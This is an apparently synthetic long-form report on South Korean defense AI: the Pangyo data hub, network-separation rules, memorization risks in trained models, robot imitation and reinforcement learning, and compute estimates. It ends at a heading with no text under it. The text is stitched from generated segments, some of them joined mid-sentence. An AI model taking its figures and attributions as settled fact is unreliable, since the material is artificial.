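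These talks fit the troop shortage better than Pangyo's task list does. A depot has level floors, standard pallets and no enemy, and robots already work in civilian warehouses with similar conditions. A machine that moved pallets all day could do the work of several soldiers without needing legs or a new sensor. But so far the two sides have agreed only to look for uses and keep cooperating. They spoke of robots assisting soldiers, and 정 reports no order for robots and no estimate of how many posts robots might save.

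Any saving in personnel would also be smaller than the number of robots suggests. 송 (2026), in *[군대가 바뀐다④] 드론 30배 늘리면 병력도 줄까…'소총 대신 조종기' 軍이 바뀐다* examines this using the ministry's goal of having about 30 times as many drones by 2040. Uncrewed machines still need people to control them, repair them, analyze their data and keep their communications working. The American MQ-9 Reaper, for example, has a basic crew of a pilot and a sensor operator on the ground, plus maintenance staff. In June the US Marine Corps set up its first unit dedicated to maintaining large uncrewed aircraft. Ground robots would probably need fewer people than this comparison suggests, because a supply robot is much simpler than a Reaper and one person might supervise several, but they still would not replace soldiers one for one.

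The military has trouble finding the people who run such machines. *ROTC 임관 충족률 78%, 부사관은 계획의 절반… 초급간부 '양성 절벽'* (오, 2026) reports that the Army's university-based officer program met only 78 percent of its commissioning target in 2026, although the Army had lowered that target by about 500 from four years earlier. For three years in a row, the number of new sergeants has been around half of what was planned. Civilian employers want the same skills. By a government count, South Korean industry was short of about 40,000 technical workers at the end of 2024.

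The government hopes to attract more technical sergeants by offering young men a choice. *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military* (Yi, 2026) describes a proposal under which ordinary conscripts would serve 10 months instead of 18, while others could sign up for longer as technical sergeants. The sergeants could become better robot operators, since 10 months gives a conscript little time to learn to run and repair complicated equipment. The plan would also make the shortage worse at first, because with the same yearly intake, a 10-month term keeps 44 percent fewer conscripts in uniform at any one time than an 18-month term.

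On the day the Pangyo hub opened, the opposition lawmaker Yoo Young-ha raised this problem at a parliamentary audit. According to 조 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 유영하 "여성 징병제 도입 논의 시작해야*, he said that raising the share of career soldiers does not by itself supply the people to fill those posts. He wanted the ministry to show first that it could recruit enough technical sergeants willing to serve for four or five years. He proposed starting a discussion of conscription for women, which would increase the number of recruits.

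The ministry says it does not expect robots to fill the gap alone. At the review meeting in November 2025, then minister Ahn Gyu-back said that the restructuring of units, personnel and combat capabilities had to be coordinated, according to the Ministry of National Defense. In each of the three stages of its August 2026 plan, the ministry would link troop cuts to new equipment, a reorganization of units and greater use of civilians. It would merge some Army corps and set up new guard brigades for the border. The total defense workforce, which includes civilian staff and part-time reservists, would fall from about 560,000 to 500,000. Based on these rounded figures, the military would lose 100,000 active troops but gain some 40,000 civilians and reservists.

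This answers the simplest form of the objection, that the ministry wants to replace soldiers with robots one for one, but it doesn't explain what happens if one part of the plan falls behind. A ministry official admitted to 뉴스토마토 that earlier reforms had caused difficulties by cutting troops too abruptly, and said the new plan would therefore spread the cuts over the years. But the number of 20-year-olds will fall as projected even if the sergeants don't sign up or the machines don't work.

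## How civilian researchers get military data

The most useful training data for a mine-detecting robot would come from the armed forces, such as sensor readings from real minefields or pictures of recovered shells. Companies and universities seldom see such data. According to 김, Noh said at the Seongnam forum on 3 December that this is because security rules keep outsiders away from the data and the military has no standard format for it, which makes it hard to train a model even for those who get access.

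Differences in format can take up much of a team's time. Radar scans are of little use unless someone has recorded which sensor made them, how deep the object lay and what it turned out to be. If one unit keeps these details in a spreadsheet and another in scanned reports, someone has to combine the two before model training can start.

Companies have the same complaint. Kim Young-sum, chief executive of the AI company Konan Technology, called obtaining data the biggest task for defense AI companies at a conference his company held in Seoul on 13 November. 김 (2026), in *국방 AI 최대 숙제는 데이터"...코난, 정보분석 AI 첫 공개*, reports that he linked the growth of three American defense technology companies, Palantir, Anduril and Shield AI, to data from the US military. Konan would profit from similar help. But Shim Seung-bae, a government adviser who heads the defense and security subcommittee of the National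 AI Strategy Committee, said at the same conference that data was piling up in field units, with too few channels to bring it to service headquarters or to the staff who work on AI (김 (2026), in *심승배 국가AI전략위 국방안보분과장 "독파모, 군에서도 쓰게 해야*).

Companies can develop some products largely without military data. At the conference, Konan showed ARGO-X, software that helps intelligence analysts compare information from many sources. In October, it had detected a change along about 24 meters of ground at Mirim airfield in Pyongyang, where North Korea rehearses parades. Konan checked this against commercial satellite images and public sources and concluded that there was little sign of a large parade. The North held a celebration performance instead. 최 (2026) reports in *평양 인근 병력 움직임 분석해 오판 막아"⋯코난테크놀로지, 'AI 참모' 아르고-X 공개* that the company will later connect the software to authorized military data. Pangyo's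 teams working on mines can't rely on commercial data in this way, because no one sells images of what is buried in the DMZ.

### Network separation and its critics

Network separation keeps the computers that hold internal data on a network with no connection to the internet, so an attacker abroad has no direct way in. But programs on the internal network cannot reach commercial cloud services or online AI models, and someone has to transfer every file by an approved route. The protection also fails if anyone connects the two networks by mistake. In 2016, hackers whom South Korea linked to North Korea got into the military's internal network through a server that was also connected to the internet.

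*Defense Tech News & Issue* (2025), a bulletin of the Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST), published an article criticizing this policy in its first issue. The article argues that separation has kept information safe but makes it impossible to adopt AI and cloud computing that South Korean companies already know how to build. One of its three authors is the chief technology officer of LIG Nex1, a large weapons maker that the rules restrict.

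The article's main target is a reform that was supposed to loosen the rules. In January 2025 the National Intelligence Service published draft guidelines for a National Network Security Framework, which sorts government data into three grades:

| Grade | Typical content | Use in the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Classified | Defense, diplomacy, core national strategy | Forbidden |
| Sensitive | Personal data, internal reports | Allowed in limited cases |
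| Open | Public websites, research papers | Allowed |

According to the article, most data held by the military and its contractors would fall into the top two grades, so adopting the framework without modification would change little for the armed forces. This forecast is plausible, but the article gives no count of files or estimate of how much research the rules have delayed.

KIST's article proposes a secure cloud that could hold even classified data, modeled on the US Department of Defense's contract for cloud services. It also proposes "zero trust", a method in which the system checks every user, device and program at each request, even on the internal network. Zero trust limits the damage that an intruder or a careless employee can do, but someone still has to decide whether a university researcher should see the data.

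The article's comparison with the United States is also weaker than it looks. FedRAMP, the US security certification the article cites, covers cloud services for unclassified government data. American clouds for secret data run on networks cut off from the public internet. The US military has therefore adopted cloud computing for secret data without giving up network separation, and South Korea could do the same.

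### A request's path through the secure zone

The secure zone at Pangyo leaves network separation in place and has researchers work where the data is stored. A company or university team first tells the military what data it needs. The military processes the data and loads it onto a server in the hub. The team then trains and tests its model inside the zone. Noh said that the center does not currently let anyone take out a model developed there.

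Teams need to know what data the military has before they can request it, and Shim said in November that a catalogue was in preparation. Teams will be able to use the closest hub, because no hub is restricted to one service's data. "You can go to Pangyo and request Navy data," he said, and teams can also request Army or Air Force data at Busan. He also said all five hubs had opened, including those at Daejeon and Yongsan.

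By his account, however, the hubs were still preparing to supply data. Three weeks later, Noh described the procedure as if it were already in use, but gave no example of a company receiving a dataset. The room and the rules exist, but it is less certain whether an outside team had trained anything on Army data by early December.

Processing, the second step, will probably be the slowest. It presumably means removing details that the team should not see, converting files and adding labels, and it takes people who both understand the data and have permission to handle it. A team may also need to make more than one request, because teams often find out what is missing from a dataset only when the first model fails, for example because all the scans come from dry soil. If the military has to prepare each new batch from scratch, a researcher could spend more time waiting for data than training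 models.

The zone also limits the size of a project because teams cannot send the data to a larger computing center. Their work has to run on the hub's eight processors, which are too few to train a large model from scratch.

### Why a trained model can be sensitive

Some of the data used to train a model may be recoverable from it, even though the model consists mostly of numbers and contains no readable documents or photographs. During training, a program adjusts the numbers so that the model's output matches the examples more closely. The model usually learns general patterns, but it can store an example almost word for word if the example appears many times or is too unusual to fit any pattern. Someone who later types in the beginning of a stored document may get the rest.

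In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues measured how much of various books the models had memorized. They took passages of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from books and calculated how likely a model was to continue with exactly the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 42 percent of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce such passages at least half the time. The models had memorized far less of most other books.

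A famous novel is an extreme case because, unlike an Army manual, it is copied and quoted all over the internet. But a team that adapts a model to a few hundred manuals may train it on them several times, and this repetition encourages memorization. The team can reduce the risk by keeping the documents outside the model and letting it look them up, as is planned for the language model at Busan, but the documents then need their own protection.

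Most of Pangyo's models will produce something other than text. A mine detector outputs a label or a probability, and a walking robot outputs movements, so nobody can get either to recite a document. An attacker might still find out whether a particular object was in the training data. A more serious risk for the Army is that North Korean engineers with a copy of the detector could test one mine casing after another until they found one that it missed. They would not need to recover any training data to do this.

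### What the ban costs

A robot in the field has to carry its model on board, so the model must leave the zone. If the robot instead sent its camera images to a server and waited for instructions, it would stop working whenever the radio link failed, and hills or jamming can easily cut a link near the border. Yang Seung-hyun, Konan's chief operating officer, said in November that AI on military equipment must keep running even when it loses communications and access to the cloud.

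Where the Army can use a finished model therefore depends on what Noh means by "outside". If the ban covers only companies and universities, soldiers could copy the model onto an Army robot under the Army's own security rules. If it covers everywhere beyond the secure zone, even a trial at another Army site would need an exception. The August agreement with Hyundai Motor Group provides for trials at testbeds in Army units, so the Army must expect to move some models out of the zone. It has not announced a procedure for doing so. It will also have to plan for the loss of a robot, for instance by encrypting the model or having the robot erase it.

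The problem for companies is that their engineers can take home what they have learned, but not the trained model. If a start-up wants to sell a similar product to a mine-clearance charity or a foreign army, it has to train a new model on other data, which may be worse or unavailable. It may also have paid for part of the first model. At Busan a small company covers at least a quarter of a project's cost, and if Pangyo's terms are similar, some companies will decide not to take part.

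The military still has good reasons to keep the models. The state supplies the data and most of the money, and a detector trained on the Army's knowledge of North Korean mines should not end up in a product that anyone can buy and take apart. Keeping the models also means the military has a working one if the supplier goes bankrupt or loses interest.

Noh acknowledged the burden on research and said the center was discussing a gradual expansion of what teams may do with data and models. He gave no date or conditions.

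### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to train on data that isn't secret. Pictures of a robot crossing a ditch on a training ground, for example, need less protection than a map of minefields. Shim said officials were separating information that must stay inside the ministry and the armed forces from information that civilian clouds may process, and he warned against making everything secret. This sorting could matter more for Pangyo than any change to the secure zone. Shim also wants the military to use civilian data centers while it waits for its own.

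Companies can also make synthetic data, which are artificial examples usually generated by a simulation. Synthetic data avoid the secrecy problem if the simulation contains no secrets. *왜 네이버가 국방에?* (최, 2026) reports that companies without access to military data already rely on synthetic or foreign public data, which can make their systems less effective and less safe in the field.

Another option is a review before release. Specialists would try to extract training data from a finished model, then approve, restrict or withhold it. South Korea's civilian data safe zones similarly let researchers take out results after a check. A team can make approval easier by adding random noise during training so that no single record has much influence, though this usually reduces accuracy, especially with small datasets. A model that passes the review could still leak data that the reviewers failed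 to extract. The review also would not address blind spots, which an enemy could look for even in a model that had passed every test for leaks. Pangyo's discussions on wider use might lead to such a review, but neither the center nor the ministry has announced one.

The government has made the most progress on keeping the model on military machines. It plans to have a common AI development platform for all the services by 2027, where developers can train models on classified data, according to *국방 AI, 군사비밀 데이터까지 활용…전군 플랫폼 새로 짠다* (이, 2026). Defense AI has mostly been limited to fields like logistics, personnel and finance, but the new platform would also take in data from weapons and command and control systems.

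The ministry and the National Information Society Agency, a state body for digital policy, published a draft specification for the project in July. 강 (2026) reports a budget of about 21.4 billion won and a duration of about 15 months from contract signing in *군사비밀 데이터도 AI 학습에 활용…국방 AI 플랫폼 고도화 착수*. The budget is about four-fifths of what Hannam's consortium gets for all five hubs over five years. The schedule is tight, since a contract signed after September 2026 would run into 2028.

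Naver Cloud, the cloud computing arm of the internet company Naver, has proposed combining these approaches. It would first build a "half-finished" model in an open environment from public data and unclassified military data. Its engineers would then take the model and the development tools into the military network and complete the model there with classified data. The company wants to start with logistics, education and administration, where data is available and results are easy to measure.

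This would suit robots fairly well. A company could teach a four-legged robot to walk and avoid obstacles without any military data, keep that model for its other customers, and leave only the military version with the Army. Shim made a related proposal for language models in November. He wants the military to start adapting the next version of South Korea's state-backed AI model as soon as it appears in early 2027, and to give soldiers access to a version on the internal network in the first half of that year. The government already plans to develop a defense model by the end of 2027, but the date for soldiers' access is Shim's own recommendation.

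### A common platform and a shared vocabulary

A model finished inside the military network may still depend on the company that built it if nobody else can run or update it. Kim Pil-soo, an executive at Naver Cloud, raised this problem at the Seongnam forum. He argued for a common platform that would let another company take over a system if its supplier had to give up the business. According to *국산 AI 써도 기업에 종속?* (김, 2026), this dependence can arise with South Korean suppliers as well as foreign ones, and the industry was still debating it two days after the forum.

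Kim also wants to connect the data and terms that the Army, Navy and Air Force use. He proposes doing this with an ontology, a formal description of what the terms in a set of data mean and how they relate. Suppose one service records a "vehicle" and another a "platform". A common file format would let one computer open both records, but it would not show whether they describe the same kind of thing. An ontology could define a truck as a type of vehicle, a vehicle as a type of platform, and each as belonging to a unit with a location. A program could then search all the records together.

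A shared vocabulary would reduce the work of preparing data for each request at Pangyo. It would also make the promised access to any service's data at any hub more useful, since a robotics team could combine Army and Marine Corps records without first learning two systems. Outside Naver, a researcher at a defense industry institute has also called for the military to rebuild its AI systems around an ontology (조 (2026), in *[기고] 국방 AI체계, 온톨로지로 재구성해야*). But the services themselves would have to agree on definitions and keep using them, which is slow administrative work that a software company can't do for them.

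Naver Cloud has a large commercial interest in defense AI. It set up its first dedicated defense unit in June 2026 and wants to supply a complete Korean defense AI platform, including the model, the cloud and the data centers (Lee (2026), in *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector*). It also offers battlefield computers and engineers who work at the customer's site, according to 장 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 네이버클라우드, 국방 AI 본게임 채비…AIDC·FDE 카드 꺼냈다*. At its defense seminar in September, the company recommended that the military pay by subscription for continuous improvements instead of buying a system once.

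A common platform can make it easier to replace suppliers, but the company that runs the platform may become the hardest to replace. The military could guard against this by owning the data definitions and sharing the technical interfaces with approved companies. It could also test whether a second company can take over a working system before it needs a replacement.

### A shared data center for defense companies

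The hubs give companies access to the military's data. Weapons makers also have sensitive design and production data of their own, which they cannot easily put in an ordinary cloud. A group of companies, universities and politicians wants to build a shared AI data center for these manufacturers. The group held its founding ceremony at the National Assembly Library on 17 September 2026, according to 김 (2026), *민관학, 방산 전용 AI 데이터센터 구축 추진…GPU·보안 공동 활용*.

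The main argument for the center is cost. Ryu Yeon-seung, the Myongji University professor who chairs the group, said small and medium-sized companies would have to spend enormous sums to buy processors and secure them. An executive at the defense manufacturer Firstec said that his company had tried to automate production and train its staff in AI, but that a single company lacked the money and people to get visible results. Park Sun-won, a Democratic Party lawmaker, wants the state to build the center first and charge companies to use it. Government agencies and researchers could use it too.

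The center would have to comply with the laws on military secrets and defense technology, which ordinary data centers are not designed to do. The group has set up five working parties, including one for security and certification, and plans to draw up a reference design and security standards. These could be useful beyond the center. If the ministry accepted a common standard for secure computing, a team might one day be able to move a large training job from a hub's secure zone to a certified data center, though nobody has announced such a link.

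The group has no building of its own. A separate project in the southern industrial city of Changwon is further along. In July 2026 the city and South Gyeongsang Province signed an investment agreement with three companies, Dnotitia, Dinocore and Shinhwa Steel, for a 100-megawatt data center reserved for the defense industry. That is enough electricity for several thousand servers like the one at Pangyo. The project is to cost 1.6555 trillion won, about 60 times Hannam's grant. Construction is due to start in July 2027 and finish in 2031. Part of the center is due to open in the first half of 2030, so it will not be available to companies during the Pangyo hub's first years.

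## How robots are trained for these tasks

The Pangyo center plans to build virtual battlefields, train and test robots in them, and collect data from robots operating in the physical world. Several training methods would fit these plans, but the center has not disclosed which methods it uses, which robots it has, or which existing AI models it starts from.

The hub's only report of progress also contains little detail about methods. Noh said on 3 December that physical AI research begun in 2026 had come close to a proof of concept about three months after the Army and the researchers started talking, according to 김. He did not name the task or give a success rate. The team probably adapted an existing model or robot, since collecting enough data to train one from scratch takes longer than that.

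Developers of such robots usually combine recordings of people operating a robot, practice in simulation, and a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. In a hypothetical example, they use all three to train a four-legged robot with one arm to move a 60-millimeter mortar shell weighing less than two kilograms. The shell lies in the grass on the slope of a firing range, and a technician has judged that moving it is safer than blowing it up in place. The robot has to walk 50 meters to the shell, pick it up, carry it to a box of sand and put it down gently.

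### Learning from demonstrations

An operator first does the job by remote control many times, using an inert shell. Each recording pairs what the robot's cameras and joint sensors registered with what the operator made the robot do next. Training then minimizes this loss, a number that measures how badly the model matches the operator:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, l)\right]$$

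Here *o* is the observation, *l* is the instruction ("put the shell in the sand") and *a* is the operator's action. π is the probability the model assigns to that action, θ is the model's adjustable numbers, and E is the average over all the recordings. A moment counts as about 0.11 in the average if the model assigns the operator's action a probability of 90 percent, and as 3.0 if it assigns 5 percent. Training changes θ in small steps to lower the average, which makes the robot more likely to do what the operator did.

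*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), which describes a robot model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, states the same goal. The model predicts a short sequence of actions at a time, which makes the motion smoother. But movements are continuous quantities, and their probabilities are hard to calculate directly. Xiaomi's model therefore learns mainly through a substitute called flow matching. The program mixes a recorded action *a* with random noise ε in a proportion τ between 0 and 1, and trains a network *v* to find the direction from the noise back to the action:

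$$L_{\text{flow}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left\|v_\theta(\tau a + (1-\tau)\varepsilon,\; o,\; l,\; \tau) - (a - \varepsilon)\right\|^2$$

When the robot is working, it starts from pure noise and follows the network's directions to a usable movement, in five steps in Xiaomi's case. Flow matching helps when a task can be done well in more than one way. If half the operators walked the robot around a rock on the left and half on the right, a model that learned the average would send the robot into the rock, but flow matching can reproduce either route.

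*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how LingBot-VLA, a model from the Chinese company Robbyant, was trained on about 20,000 hours of remote-controlled work by nine types of two-armed robot. Some operators used virtual reality equipment, and others moved a matching pair of arms that the robot copied. For each task in a later test, the team recorded 150 demonstrations and kept the best 130. Operators changed the positions of the objects each time and slowed down before touching anything, practices that would also suit work with explosives.

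Xiaomi collected data more cheaply by giving people handheld grippers with cameras, so they could record a task without a robot. The company gathered more than 100,000 hours this way and used another AI model to describe each clip in words. Bomb disposal technicians could do the same with inert shells to record their own handling techniques. The Army could also log the camera images and commands whenever a team uses one of its existing remote-controlled robots. These robots have different bodies, but Xiaomi's method partly solves this problem by recording how the gripper moves relative to its last position, a measure that works much the same on any arm.

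Small errors add up in imitation learning. If the robot stops three centimeters too far left, its camera shows the shell from an angle that no operator recorded, so the next movement is likely to be worse. The usual remedy is to let the robot try, have an operator take over when it goes wrong, and add the corrections to the training data. In the example, the operator would deliberately start some demonstrations with the gripper in a bad position.

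### Practice in simulation

Walking is harder to demonstrate, because an operator can't control a dozen leg joints at once. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. A robot falls thousands of times while learning to walk, so it practices in a simulator, where many copies can learn at once without breaking. Simulation also avoids the danger of trial and error near live shells.

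For the walk to the shell, the program could give the robot points for getting closer and staying upright, and deduct points for falling, moving jerkily or touching the shell with a foot. The choice of rewards matters because a robot that gets points only for speed may learn to kick the shell out of its way.

The simulation-to-reality gap is the drop in performance when a robot trained in simulation is used in the real world. If the robot reaches the shell in 95 percent of simulated attempts but only 70 percent of real ones under similar conditions, the gap is 25 percentage points. It arises because the real ground is softer, the motors respond later or the camera is noisier than in the simulator. Reinforcement learning can widen the gap, since the robot may come to depend on a quirk of the simulator.

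Developers narrow the gap by varying the physical conditions at random, a method called domain randomization. The goal of training is then the average reward over many versions of the world:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\,\xi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

ξ is one set of physical conditions, which the program draws from a chosen range *p*. *r* is the reward at each step *t*, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. In one attempt the slope might be dry and the motors strong. In the next, the ground could have a quarter of the grip, the arm could carry two kilograms and the motor commands could arrive 30 milliseconds late. A robot that copes with all of these has a better chance on a real slope, which is roughly one more variation. Many walking controllers also use a short memory of recent steps to work out how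 slippery the ground is.

Choosing the range takes judgment. The real slope falls outside a range that is too narrow, but if the range is too wide, the robot learns a slow, crouching walk that is safe on any terrain without performing well on it. Pangyo's data from physical operation would be valuable here because engineers can measure how a real robot's motors behave and how its feet slip on an Army training ground, then set the ranges to match.

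Choi and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea added a model of how sand pushes back against a foot to their simulator and varied the sand's properties (*Learning quadrupedal locomotion on deformable terrain*, 2023). Their four-legged robot then ran at about 3 meters per second on a soft beach. He, Zhang and colleagues trained a four-legged robot and a humanoid to pick safe places for their feet on a height map of the ground (*Attention-based map encoding for learning generalized legged locomotion*, 2025). Both robots could cross courses with gaps and few footholds. In the example, a robot with such a map could also treat the area around the shell as ground it must not step on.

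Gripping is harder to simulate than walking. How a rusty shell comes loose from wet soil depends on suction, roots and the shape of the rust, and small errors in the simulated contact forces change the result. Developers can train most of the walking in simulation but will probably need many real demonstrations to train the hand. They cannot use simulation to find out how hard a knock a corroded fuze will withstand, so bomb disposal specialists have to set the force limit.

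### NC AI's simulator for ADD

For the most relevant South Korean simulation project, ADD chose NC AI and Hyundai Rotem, a maker of tanks and trains, to develop a simulator based on physical AI and a modular robotic system for future battlefields (Lee, June 2026). The simulator will use a digital twin, a virtual copy of equipment and its surroundings, to coordinate several uncrewed systems. One of its stated aims is to reduce the simulation-to-reality gap.

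*네이버도 NC AI도 뛰어들었다…떠오르는 신시장 '국방 AI'* (조, 2026) describes NC AI's origins in the game industry as an advantage. Game developers have years of practice building large virtual spaces, which robots and drones need for training. However, training requires more accurate physics than a game, which only has to look right. If a virtual shell rolls down a slope a little too slowly, no player will care, but a robot trained on it may learn to grab at the wrong moment.

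In the ADD project, NC AI is responsible for the world model. A world model learns from data to predict what will happen next, given the current situation and the robot's action, whereas an ordinary simulator calculates motion from physical equations. A world model can pick up effects that are hard to put into equations, such as grass bending under a gripper. Its predictions can also be convincing but wrong, especially in situations missing from its training data, and a robot that practices in it will learn those errors.

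NC AI presented a lightweight world model in March 2026. Its success rates on 18 core tasks were close to those of Nvidia's Cosmos, and it needed about a quarter of the processors that the best global models use. For a site as small as Pangyo, needing fewer processors would matter more than a slightly better score. The result is still weak evidence of how the model would handle minefields or shells, which need their own data.

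NC AI is doing similar work for factories. It has joined a civilian program worth 1.4131 trillion won from 2026 to 2030, in which it will build virtual copies of factories, generate training data in them and test robot models there (문, 2026, *NC AI, '1조4131억원 규모' 피지컬 AI 국가 프로젝트 참여*). In July it also agreed to work with the robotics company CMES. The two companies want to use data from real workplaces to improve the simulation, then put the trained models back on the robots (문, 2026, *NC AI-씨메스로보틱스, 피지컬 AI 기술 협력 위한 MOU 체결*). They name training data and the transfer from simulation to reality as the main problems of physical AI.

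Pangyo's virtual battlefields could use the same cycle, and perhaps the same software. ADD and the center have not announced any such link, and the two state-funded teams may build similar virtual terrain separately.

### From camera images to movement

Vision-language-action models help a robot that can already walk and grip to find the shell and interpret the technician's instructions. Developers usually start with a model trained on pictures and text from the internet, which already encodes roughly what "shell", "box" and "gently" mean. They then add a component that generates movements and train the combined model on demonstrations. Wu and colleagues' model, for example, takes the instruction, the joint positions and images from three cameras, and produces the next 50 actions.

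A large model is too slow to keep a robot balanced, because the legs need new commands many times a second. Some developers therefore split the work. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes several systems in which a slower model chooses the next subtask and a faster one carries it out. One of them, NaVILA, was built for legged robots. Its slower model reads the camera images and outputs short commands such as "move forward 75 centimeters", and a walking controller trained in simulation turns those commands into steps.

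The example robot could work the same way. The technician marks the shell on a screen and types an instruction. The upper model breaks the instruction into walking, stopping one meter away, gripping and carrying. The walking controller is trained in simulation, and the arm learns its movements mostly from demonstrations. At the gripping step, the system should stop and show the technician a close-up image, since the rust or a bent fuze may be visible only up close. Developers have to build this pause into the software, because the model would otherwise continue with the next most likely action.

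The division is harder with humanoids, because bending down to a shell moves the legs, back and arms together. Google DeepMind announced whole-body control of humanoids in July (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). However, a four-legged robot with an arm is a simpler design for handling one small shell on a slope.

### What eight processors can do

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the small pieces into which the program splits images, words and actions. For each token, calculating the output takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four. Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁹) = 1.8 × 10²¹ operations.

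Nvidia rates a server with eight B300 processors at 36 petaflops, or 36 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, in the 16-bit format that is common in training. That figure relies on a shortcut that skips half of the multiplications, which ordinary training can't use, so the usable peak is 18 petaflops. The processors also spend time waiting for data and for each other, so a well-tuned program may reach about 40 percent of 18 petaflops, or 7.2 petaflops. At that speed the run would take 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days. At 20 percent, it would take almost six days.

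| Parameters | Operations for 100 billion tokens | Time on eight B300s at 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 2.9 days |
| 10.5 billion | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 10 days |
| 552 billion | 3.3 × 10²³ | about 530 days |

The middle row is the size of Xiaomi's largest version. The last row is the size of the model in *ScaleVLA* (2026), and its estimate assumes that every parameter takes part in every calculation. In any case, a model that large would not fit in the memory of a server with eight B300s. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 8.8 terabytes for this model, and Nvidia lists 2.1 terabytes for the server.

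The first row's estimate of 2.9 days can be checked against a published training speed. Wu and colleagues' software processed 261 training samples per second on eight processors. If a sample with three camera images comes to about 1,000 tokens, 100 billion tokens are 100 million samples, and the run would take 4.4 days at that speed. The two estimates are reasonably close, given how rough both are.

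Adapting a finished model takes far less computing than training one from scratch. *RoboAlign* (2026) trained a vision-language model for about 30 hours on eight of Nvidia's older H200 processors, followed by one hour of reinforcement learning. It then trained the robot's movements on two still older A100s at about an hour per 10,000 steps, or about three hours for the 30,000 steps used for a real robot. By Nvidia's ratings, eight B300s are 2.25 times as fast as eight H200s, which would cut the 30 hours to about 13. The experiments in *PriorVLA* (2026) also ran on eight processors. The survey lists a model that trains in eight hours on a single consumer graphics card.

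The hub can therefore train a robot model of a few billion parameters in less than a week and adapt one in a day or two. This is better than one might expect from eight processors, although three projects have to share them. It is unclear whether the shared infrastructure from Hannam's consortium gives Pangyo any more processors.

The center will probably want some graphics cards as well as the B300s to render images of virtual battlefields, such as a muddy shell in evening light. Nvidia designed the B300 for AI calculations and left out the ray-tracing circuits found in its graphics cards. Its robot simulator, Isaac Sim, uses those circuits to produce realistic camera images. The B300s can still train a walking controller, which needs little or no imagery.

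### Data is the tighter limit

The 100 billion tokens in the estimate correspond to 100 million samples, or nearly 28,000 hours of recordings at one sample per second. An operator who recorded for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need 14 years to produce them, not counting the time spent putting the shell back in the grass. Eight processors can process the same data in three days.

Xiaomi's team trained the 5-billion-parameter version of its model on different shares of about 20,000 hours of data. With 2,500 or 5,000 hours, the error on new examples fell at first and then rose again, a sign that the model was memorizing its training data. With 10,000 or 20,000 hours, the error kept falling. The team also compared models of 2, 5 and 10 billion parameters on the full 20,000 hours. Larger models did better, but model size made less difference than the amount of data. The team concluded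 that data was the main bottleneck at this scale. Wu and colleagues found that success kept improving as training data increased from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with no sign of leveling off.

Pangyo cannot collect that much data, but it doesn't have to if it starts from someone else's model. After its general training, Xiaomi's model learned four difficult tasks with an average of less than 10 hours of data each. It succeeded 75 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for π0.5, an established competitor. Ten hours would be about 300 two-minute demonstrations with the shell, which a small team could record in a week or two. Training on them for 20 passes at Wu and colleagues' speed would take 46 minutes with one sample per second of recording, or about 23 hours with 30.

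Ten hours on one slope with one kind of shell would not be enough to train a useful robot, however. The Army would need recordings that cover other munitions, soils, seasons and times of day, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Pangyo could contribute most by building this varied collection, since companies that make household and factory robots have no reason to record it. Speakers at a June 2026 forum hosted by four lawmakers made a similar argument about physical AI in general, calling for robot training facilities and standardized data, according to 정 (2026), in *“로봇용 태권도장 필요”…피지컬 AI 강국, 中企 지원·훈련 인프라가 열쇠*.

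Choosing a starting model is partly a security question. Robbyant has released its model and code, and Xiaomi has promised to do so, but both companies are Chinese. The South Korean Army might prefer Nvidia's openly available GR00T models or a domestic one, even if a Chinese model performed better.

### How well such robots work now

The best recent result comes from car factories. Google DeepMind released the vision-language-action model Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) reports 96 percent success in a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines. At plants in Hungary and Germany, Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 moved metal brackets from bulk bins into containers in the order the line needed them. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands while another model followed the overall job. Google DeepMind did not disclose the number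 of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line (凤凰网, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026).

Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of additional training had improved the model considerably and that its performance dropped only slightly on the real factory line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). This is encouraging for a center that wants to adapt existing models, but a factory has level floors, steady light and the same brackets every day, and dropping a bracket does no harm.

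Google DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 other tasks, with less even results. It closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 percent of attempts and moved a hanging cup to a table in 75 percent, but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52 percent (智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026)). Progress is fast, since the previous model moved the cup in 29 percent of attempts and never completed the other two tasks. Moving the cup is perhaps the closest comparison to handling the shell, and a robot that fails in one attempt out of four is not ready to carry a live shell.

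In one of the largest tests on real machines, Wu and colleagues compared several models on 100 tabletop tasks, with 25 robots and 22,500 attempts. Their own model did best but finished only 17 percent of its attempts, though it completed about 35 percent of the steps on average. On a separate, simulated benchmark it scored 87 to 89 percent. The tasks were different, so the difference in scores is not a clean measure of the simulation-to-reality gap, but it is a good reason not to judge a robot by its simulated score. The study dates from January 2026, and newer models would probably do better. The test conditions were also easier than those on a firing range, since the robots' bases stayed fixed and all the objects lay on a table.

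### Mud, smoke, jamming and rare objects

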